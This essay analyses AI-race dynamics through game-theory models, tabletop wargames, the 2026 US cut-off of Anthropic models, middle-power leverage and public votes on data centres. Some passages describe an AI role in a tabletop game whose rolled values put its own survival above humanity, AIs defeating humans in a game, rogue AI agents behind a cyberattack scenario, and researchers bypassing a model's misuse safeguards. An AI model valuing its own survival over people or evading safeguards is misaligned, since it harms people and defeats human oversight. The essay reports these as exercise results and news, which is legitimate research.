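More teams usually mean more risk, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

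No actor outside the race appears in the model. A disaster would presumably hurt many people, but the model counts only the teams' losses. No government can fine a reckless team, no customer can refuse its product, and no supplier can withhold chips. The remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest therefore all change the race itself. Teams could merge, build trust, agree on common aims, or keep their capabilities secret. Some remedies would work very well if anyone could achieve them. Halving enmity, for example, cuts the risk for two uninformed teams at *μ* = 1 from 50% to zero.

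Armstrong and colleagues discuss what "we" could do about enmity and the number of teams. The "we" they are advising isn't a player in their model, so the model can't show whether "we" would have the power or the motive to act.

There is some evidence that people behave as such models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment is about how racers affect each other and provides little evidence about how anyone outside the race could influence them.

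### Two labs and an outsider

An invented game with two labs shows how leaving a player out of a model can hide a remedy. Each lab chooses to be safe or fast. The winner gets a payoff of 10 and the loser gets 4, because it still benefits from its rival's technology. If both labs make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast lab beats a safe one 90% of the time. If a fast lab wins, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing.

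A fast lab facing a safe one can therefore expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or 7.6. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs:

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is Safe | 7 | 3.88 |
| Lab is Fast | 7.6 | 5.6 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 5.6 each, although each would have got 7 if both had been safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with only two players, the obvious solutions are a binding agreement, a merger or more trust.

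Now suppose an outsider can impose a cost, *p*, on any lab that goes fast. The outsider might be a regulator who issues fines, a supplier state that delays chip deliveries, or voters who elect a government that taxes reckless companies. Both numbers in the Fast row fall by *p*, with these results:

- If *p* is below 0.6, both labs still race.
- At 0.6, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium, because a lab no longer gains by abandoning it. Mutual racing remains one too.
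- Above 1.72, mutual safety is the only equilibrium.

In the middle range, a lab's choice depends largely on what it expects its rival to do. If *p* is 1, a lab prefers to be safe only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will be. A moderate cost might therefore keep labs safe if they start that way, but fail to stop a race already under way. The cost here is an expected cost, so a regulator who catches only half of the offenders has to double the fine.

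The outsider can end the race without building AI or negotiating with anyone, as long as it controls something the labs want. Someone who studied the two-player version would never find this remedy, because the outsider isn't one of the players.

So far, though, the model represents the outsider only as a number, which makes it a constraint rather than a decision-maker with payoffs of its own. Suppose a supplier state would lose 50 in a disaster. A 20% chance of disaster is then an expected loss of 10, so the state should be willing to lose up to 10 to move both labs from Fast to Safe. If withholding chips would lose it 15 in sales and American goodwill, it will keep delivering them. A modeller who adds an outsider and assumes that it will act makes the problem look easier than it is.

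The payoffs matter as much as the list of players. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest once it takes the dangers seriously. The two-lab game partly supports this. If the labs thought a fast winner had at least a 27% chance of causing a disaster, instead of 20%, mutual safety would be an equilibrium without any outsider. Mutual racing would also remain an equilibrium until that chance reached about 71%, so the labs would still need some way to coordinate.

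A model with very few players can still have a hopeful result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has only two players, both states, and finds conditions in which self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. It acknowledges that many people within each nation shape its policy, and that a ruling party is also competing to stay in power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, concedes that companies and smaller states may be involved, but maintains that its core result would hold in a race with more players. That may be true if the added players are also racing, but an electorate or a chip supplier has different moves, so there is no particular reason to expect the result to hold when they are included.

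In a few models, the public makes decisions. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), companies decide whether to pay the extra cost of making a safe product, and users decide whether to adopt it. If users refuse everything, a safe company loses the money it spent on safety and an unsafe one loses nothing, so blanket refusal gives companies no reason to be careful. Users need to know which products are safe, and investigative journalism might help them find out. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also includes regulators and commentators as players. It builds on an earlier finding that development was safe only when users based their trust in companies on how effective the regulators were.

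However, these users have a move in the game only as customers, so people who are affected by AI but never buy it have none. Customers also can't refuse a product that isn't for sale, such as the most dangerous systems in *AI 2027*.

### Voters as dice

Role-play allows more improvisation than a payoff table. Intelligence Rising, which probably has the longest published record of any exercise about advanced AI, began in 2017 as free-form role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report more than 30 early events, in which players could be health ministries, robotics firms, advocacy groups or the United Nations. The three designers then developed a more structured version with eight roles: the US and Chinese presidents, their defence ministers, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet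 and Tencent. They acknowledge that favouring the perspective of powerful actors over that of marginalised ones was a limitation.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard game, the teams are two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, in public or in secret. The facilitator then works out what happens.

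Dice rolls represent American voters. Every two turns, or four years of game time, the facilitator rolls to decide the US election, allowing for factors such as unrest over unemployment or foreign interference. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator can also require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company.

Voters can change the outcome this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe elections as disruptive, especially when the presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican, because other states can no longer rely on earlier agreements. Gruetzemacher also said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". This is the perspective of a president with a long-term plan. A player representing voters might have described the same election as their only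 chance to influence that plan.

Taiwan has no team either. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, mainly for the computing power. The facilitators found that cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the leading team the chance to delay its most advanced AI. No team delayed over imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk.

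All of this evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these biases, and also that their impressions aren't independent because they regularly compared notes. Some of the findings were also partly built into the rules. For example, companies outpaced governments in most games, but the designers had made companies race ahead unless governments acted early.

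At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI or AI governance, or were training to. The players were mostly young, well educated and affluent, and lived in Europe or North America. Many were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The facilitators noticed that the Chinese team was typically more responsible and predictable than the American one, but this may reflect how Western players imagine China more than how China behaves.

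### Exercises for cabinets

RAND's Day After AGI exercises include a narrower set of decision-makers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

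*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Players wanted to prepare for a confrontation if they blamed China, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help, which no one in the room could say China would give.

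Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former government officials filled the rest. The public came up in two of the runs. Players worried that people might panic, and later that they might take matters into their own hands. Smith and colleagues conclude that officials would need a way to track the public's mood, which treats the public as a constraint.

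Another report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of a different scenario. The players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. All of them were advising the same president, so the difference came from their beliefs about the danger, not their roles.

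This choice of players suits RAND's purpose, which is to find out what the US government should prepare. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a similar exercise with players from across the American national security system. But we can't learn much from these exercises about how China, the companies or the public would respond, because those actors are only described in briefings and imagined by the players.

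*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes RAND Europe exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, and the cabinet loses its leverage over the problem.

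The European officials discussed some remedies that an American cabinet might also want, such as independent experts to test AI models and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. They also had to decide how much intelligence to share with allies, and found that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. They identified public funding and government purchasing as ways to make a developer share more information. These cabinets were decision-makers throughout, but what they could achieve depended on whether the developer needed anything from them. The American players faced different scenarios, so it is hard to tell how much the Europeans' recommendations were shaped by their roles.

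### Two attempts at a pause

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts with the pace of progress in *AI 2027* and lets the players change what happens next. Steven Adler's *A Crisis Simulation Changed How I Think About AI Risk* describes a session in which Adler played the AI. There were about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety community. The organisers had chosen characters with influence over AI development and its effects. At the start, Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and it ended up preferring its own survival to what was right for humanity.

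The 2026 version of the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, gives the press and public a role alongside the US government, China, the leading AI company's management, its safety team, and the AIs. The scenario begins in January 2028, and each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months. The facilitator, whom the organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world, including the European Union and Bolivia, and decides the outcome of disputed cyberattacks.

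One participant's account of two of these games bears on who is able to lead. In one game, an unusually worried and competent US government organised an international pause, as in Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The participant explains that the two governments had very different things to offer. When the US proposed a pause, China's alternative was to lose the race, so almost any deal that gave it a share of the future was attractive. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care much about the risk of an AI takeover. It couldn't even persuade economic partners like Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US.

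Brazil's refusal is plausible, and it resembles the behavior of the supplier state that would rather keep delivering chips. But Brazil wasn't among the roles the participant listed, so the facilitator may well have made the decision. If so, it shows how one well-informed person expects Brazil to behave. A Brazilian diplomat playing Brazil might have asked for something in return, or formed a group with other countries too weak to resist the US alone.

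One game of each kind can't show that an American-led pause would succeed or that a Chinese-led one would fail. The AI's values came from a random draw, which could have made one game harder than the other. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. People who volunteer for such games probably also share many assumptions about AI, and playing again with the same people wouldn't remove them.

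A single game can still reveal a problem that nobody had considered. In the China-led game, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made each month of Taiwan's chip production much more valuable. There is also some evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict together forecast the real decisions much more accurately than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. The researchers could check those forecasts against what the parties did, but nobody can yet do the same for forecasts about a pause on superintelligence.

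### What happened when outsiders got a seat

Gruetzemacher and colleagues address adding players most directly in a footnote. In the early free-form games, they tried teams that neither had advanced AI research nor directly governed it. These teams had few available actions and usually didn't change the outcome much. The researchers think this may reflect a real imbalance of power, and they may be right. But a free-form game depends heavily on the facilitator's idea of how the world works. A facilitator who doubts that a boycott could hurt Alphabet will rule that it didn't, and the result will seem to confirm that doubt.

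The Endgame, a game with about 40 players and three quick rounds, had a team called The Public. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the team's three members only grumbled for two rounds and then tried to launch a coup against the US government, an attempt that was never resolved. An earlier version had an EU team, but the designer dropped it because its players had little to do.

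This is a reasonable way to design an enjoyable evening, but it favours actors who are always busy. The same write-up calls the chipmaker TSMC vital but suggests it might be dull to play. Suppliers can have a lot of power and rarely use it, and the public may do nothing for years before an election or a strike. Three people also can't represent much of how millions would organise. The write-up proposes letting spectators vote, or having individual players act as labour or human rights leaders who decide what their supporters do.

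A game in Warsaw in September 2025 gave outsiders many more seats. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement. In four rounds over three hours, they played governments and AI labs, but also food companies, campaigners, funders and the media.

The campaigners did badly. They ran huge campaigns in Africa against cheap Chinese chicken from AI-run farms, but consumers cared more about price and availability. They also organised a strike by vegan employees of a leading AI company, which worked until the company no longer needed human staff. The US government then ordered the company to fire them. One player felt that ordinary social movement tactics "didn't have time to play out". This may be a realistic warning about fast AI progress, but a three-hour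 game with four rounds also disadvantages a strategy that takes years. The organisers offer the results as a starting point for planning, not a prediction.

The European Union had more success. It blocked the Chinese chicken on regulatory grounds, and China offered a cage-free version because it wanted access to EU customers. This didn't slow the AI race, which was heading towards a world war by the final turn.

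## What smaller states have been able to do

In the Warsaw game, the Chinese exporters gave way because they wanted European customers. European governments were the ones that wanted something in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two of the best American AI models and allied officials had to ask for it back. *AI 2027* portrays such governments as bystanders, while *Europe 2031* portrays them as decision-makers. The June episode is probably the best real test so far of which portrayal is more accurate.

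### The June 2026 cut-off

Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In early April, Anthropic gave a preview version to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. According to a commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, foreign diplomats were frustrated that the first participants were all American. In early June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries.

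On 9 June Anthropic released two models that share the same underlying system. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards against misuse, went to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could still use the older preview version.

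The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't think this justified withdrawing the model, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

G7 leaders were due to meet in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, which gave the allies an unusually good chance to respond. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed a possible exemption for "trusted partners", mainly with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. These partners could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The National (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that access was in everyone's interest because American and European financial systems are connected, and added that Europe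 was becoming a leading market for industrial AI. President Macron of France met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

The White House answered that the president had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. In a joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models, techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. Both models were still unavailable when the summit ended.

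On 26 June Lutnick approved the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). American organisations got it back first. The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners.

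### Whether the allies influenced the reversal

The outcome for the deletion test is the US government's decision to lift the controls at the end of June. Anthropic explains this decision without mentioning any foreign government. It says it trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and promised US officials earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. DW also reports that Lutnick's letter tied the decision to commitments from Anthropic, including proactive work on security.

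These explanations aren't conclusive. Neither the company nor the administration had much reason to credit foreign pressure, even if it helped. The phrase "trusted partners" appeared in Lutnick's letter less than two weeks after allied delegates had discussed it with him, which may not be a coincidence. But he used it first to let American organisations back in, so the allies may have supplied the phrase and gained little else.

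American interests were enough to explain a quick reversal. Anthropic's American customers had lost their access too, and the order undermined a programme President Trump had created in July 2025 to sell allies complete AI systems, from the infrastructure to the models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the abrupt removal of access showed the export strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

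The new filter, the promises and the annoyed American customers would all have been there without the allies' diplomacy, so the allies' role in the reversal is unclear. The evidence supports calling it a "constraint" at most. The allies may have mattered more as a market than as governments, because an export programme needs foreign buyers whether or not their leaders complain.

The allies also chose to be cautious. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France kept subjects off the agenda if the US was unlikely to engage with them, including broad governance of digital technology. France could have published separate declarations with the other members and guest countries, but it didn't want to risk alienating Trump. This may have been sensible, but because the allies only made polite requests, Evian doesn't show what a threat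 would have achieved.

### What middle powers could withhold or offer

Chip-making is the most obvious source of leverage. The Dutch government could refuse to license exports of ASML's chip-printing machines, or Taiwan's could do the same for AI chips, until it got what it wanted. Existing data centres would keep running, but the supply of new chips would shrink.

The Dutch government has used this power, though in support of American policy. Under pressure from Washington, it has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The United States and eight partners have also agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Using the same power against the United States would be much riskier, because ASML's machines contain American components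 and Taiwan relies on American weapons. An export ban would also take months to hurt American AI companies, whereas Washington cut off Europe's access to Fable 5 in an afternoon.

Data centres need land, electricity and permits, so a country that can provide all three could demand a share of the computing power in return. The United Arab Emirates has made such a bargain, and a data centre for OpenAI's Stargate project is under construction in Abu Dhabi. But the chips need American export licences. The host could cut the power in a dispute, but the machines would then sit idle, and the company could move its work elsewhere. Each host also has less leverage if other countries are offering sites.

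A large market gives governments a different kind of leverage. A company that wants to sell in Europe must follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to build two versions of its product. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* notes that the EU's AI Act created the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies, so European lawmakers have been decision-makers about some of what these companies must do.

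The same power is much weaker when a government wants access to something. A regulator can set conditions a company must meet before selling, but can't make it sell, especially if another government has forbidden the sale. In mid-June no European bank had access to Mythos, even though experts feared that attackers could use such a model against banks. The EU was still asking for a chance to study it. Market rules also do little to constrain models that a company never sells.

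Some smaller states could serve as inspectors whom rival powers trust. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centres. Both might accept inspectors from Switzerland or Singapore, who could check the chips and report whether each side was complying without passing on what else they saw. No state has used this kind of leverage yet because the two governments haven't signed an agreement that would need it. Singapore has had some success with a more modest task, bringing American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

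Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, is the nearest working example of an outside inspector. Its staff helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, though it has since withdrawn the request. Testing can give Britain expertise that American companies value, but its access to models depends on the goodwill of those companies and the US government. Chinese officials would also be unlikely to regard a close American ally as neutral.

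The most ambitious option is for several countries to build their own frontier models together, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes. In an interview with Reed, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, which is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the combined economic output of the G7 countries other than the United States. Those countries could afford it, but they would be spending the money for years before they knew whether the result could compete. Although the project is meant to make them independent of the United States, they would probably need American-designed chips to start it.

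The June cut-off made the idea more popular. According to Fortune (2026), the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. So far most governments have preferred to spend separately. Brookings counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to give each country some AI under its own control. Few of these projects can be anywhere near the size Leicht has in mind.

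Leicht has also argued, with Ball, for a cheaper approach. They say in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A hospital system may gain more from using an American model well than from using a mediocre domestic model badly. But this approach relies on continued access to frontier models, and it looked safer when they published it in February than it did on 12 June.

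### Carnegie's four worlds

How much a country should give up for leverage depends on how much it would lose without the best models. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, base *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) on this idea. They describe four possible worlds, which differ in how fast the leading models improve and in the "frontier premium", meaning how much better those models are than cheap substitutes, such as models anyone can download.

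In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead. One or a few companies build advanced systems that others can't easily copy, partly because they have learned to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to restrict access to the best models, which it does more aggressively as they gain military uses. For some middle powers, the best option is then a position in the supply chain, or some other tie, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

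The other three strategies in the table are what the two variables and the worlds' names imply.

| World | Progress | Gap between best and cheap models | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for a place in the top tier, and keep cheaper models in reserve |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise government and industry quickly around models anyone can get |
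| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Put cheap models to better use than competitors do |

The best way to spend money would be quite different in each world. A country that spent heavily on a national model would have wasted much of the money if cheap models turned out to be nearly as good. A country that relied on cheap models would be in trouble in Chokepoint World. The three Carnegie researchers acknowledge that the variables aren't fully independent, since training with more computing power may speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one quadrant to another.

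They therefore look for strategies that work in several scenarios. Leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost all of them, and most useful where the danger to middle powers is greatest. Where the right choice isn't clear, governments can gather information and keep their options open, but waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know how much AI would depend on them.

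Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the June restrictions as the beginning of Chokepoint World, but the evidence is more mixed. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The frontier premium for that task was close to zero, and a French company could have switched models and lost little. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so losing it mattered more. A country can therefore be in different worlds for different uses of AI.

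In the matrix, middle powers decide how to prepare but have little control over the speed of progress or the size of the gap. In this respect, Carnegie's researchers expect less of them than do writers who think middle powers could change the course of AI development.

### The argument about acting together

A third think tank, London's Chatham House, has published some of the strongest arguments for cooperation. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together than apart. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on Britain to advance that cooperation. Chatham House's analysis of the Evian summit proposes a permanent alliance of market economies that excludes both the United States and China, built on growing trade ties between the EU and the CPTPP, a mostly Pacific trade bloc. Brookings'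 *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency.

The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The Indian politician Manish Tewari offers a reason for the dependence in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* (2026). In his view, middle powers criticise the great-power order but can't shape it. The old liberal order gave them some attention and a part in setting norms in exchange for their military and diplomatic support. On that view, a great power granted them their influence and could also take it away.

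Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at Chatham House, thinks both sides are watching the wrong actors. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) responds to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's warning that middle powers must get "at the table" or end up "on the menu". Newman argues that private companies reached the table first, and notes that Nvidia's market value is between the annual outputs of Germany and Japan. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company's value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while national output is what a country produces in one year. A better point is that governments now rely on private companies for abilities that used to belong to national agencies.

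The June episode counts against Newman's larger claim. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same day, switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users. A state was plainly in charge, but that state was the United States. Newman says only that middle powers have a marginal part in AI, not that states have become bystanders, and the episode fits the point about middle powers well.

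Some of this disagreement is about what agency means. Brookings is mainly concerned with preserving a country's own choices, such as which models its hospitals use. A group of middle powers could achieve that and still have no influence over whether an American company builds superintelligence. Rachman could therefore be right about their influence over American companies while Brookings is right about their control over their own choices.

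These governments would find it hard to stick together, as an invented example shows. Suppose Washington will restore access only if at least three countries jointly withhold something it needs. Access is worth 5 to each country, and each loses 2 by withholding. If exactly three hold firm, each ends up with 3. None of them wants to leave, because the effort would fail and the one that left would get 0. Now suppose Washington privately offers one of them access if it leaves. That country gets 5 instead of 3, and the other two each lose 2 and get no access.

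A fourth member would help, because Washington would then have to win over two countries instead of one. But each member would also have a reason to let the other three do the work. A "trusted partners" scheme also has a weakness, because it lets Washington decide who is trusted. Britain has the hardest choice, because leading a group that Washington disliked would risk its institute's early access to American models.

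### New money for middle-power research

In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make the arrival of advanced AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications closed on 23 October. The advisers include Leicht and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney, who drafted the call, share the common view that the first AI systems able to outdo humans at AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, but they add that this "doesn't make everyone else a bystander".

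The call is for projects that help governments recognise what is at stake, build leverage, use it to make AI safer, and help the great powers coordinate. This is good evidence that at least some funders of AI safety work want a longer list of decision-makers. It is weaker evidence that the longer list is correct, because the funders want middle powers to have a say and are paying people to find ways to make that happen. Their grants will also produce more texts that present middle powers as decision-makers, so a future count of such texts will partly reflect the funding.

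The middle powers Hazell and Delaney have in mind are the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with blocs like the EU. Taiwan isn't on the list, despite its chip factories, and neither is India. Applicants could make a case for others, but all ten countries listed are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

### States with little to withhold

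Most African countries have no chip industry, no frontier AI lab and no market large enough to give their governments leverage over AI companies. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Iluobe and Selvan examined what some of these governments want from AI. They read 35 speeches and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, and AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific its institutional plans were.

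All fourteen strategies strongly emphasized development, but their attention to safety varied. Nigeria and Morocco rated high on safety, while six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, rated low. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' public statements scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish between "proximate" risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, and "structural" risks, such as a few states or companies gaining too much power or advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people. African governments write mostly about proximate risks and say little about structural ones. The exceptions are Kenya, whose strategy discusses the power of technology platforms, and Morocco, which has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other country in the study.

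One explanation is that a government short of clinics and electricity will put those first. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but point out that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already affecting African countries, and that large technology firms influence governments' priorities. Lack of leverage may be another reason. A national strategy lists what a government intends to do, and Benin can do something about data protection but very little about superintelligence. If so, officials may know about frontier risks that their strategies leave out. The omission still makes it easier for strategy writers elsewhere to ignore these countries, since there are few official positions to cite.

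Even a smaller state's invitation to the discussion can depend on another country. Kenya and Egypt were among the guest countries at Evian while the allies discussed access to American models. Kenya was invited instead of South Africa because Trump had threatened to boycott the summit if South Africa attended.

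## What publics and workers have been able to do

The governments with the least influence over AI companies mostly had nothing the companies needed. Ordinary people in the United States are in a somewhat better position. Residents can refuse land and permits for data centres, workers can stop working, and employees of frontier labs can stop doing the research or tell outsiders about it. These three groups wanted different things in 2025 and 2026 and had different amounts of success, though strategy writers often merge them into "the public" or "society".

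### What Americans think of the pace

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. As Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

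About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the lowest share for any of the six aims listed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In most of the scenarios, competing with China is the US government's main reason to hurry.

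In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts. The voters wanted slower development than the experts did. More than half of each group thought that treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs should manage the risks, and about 26% of the voters chose technology companies. The expert figures deserve some caution because the 120 experts came from 8,000 people invited to take part.

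So far, the majority view has had little effect on federal policy. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit. Although 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI, the Democrats aren't an obvious alternative. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *AI 2027* predicted that voters would face much the same problem in its 2028 primaries.

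### Local votes on data centres

Voters have had more success against data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected four attempts to rezone land. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures and finds that the side favouring restrictions won 46, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes.

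Voters in a binding referendum on land use are decision-makers about that land, but their vote doesn't always determine what happens to it. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, but the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart by then. If the outcome in question is whether the project went ahead, the vote fails the deletion test, although the petition may have helped to drive the developer away. Ashville, Ohio, looks like a clearer success for voters, who overturned the village's deal with the company EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant.

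The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The measure's wording didn't mention data centres. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. People seem more willing to vote against a building they can picture than for a procedure. This could make it harder to win public support for *A Narrow Path* or MIRI's draft agreement, which consist largely of procedures.

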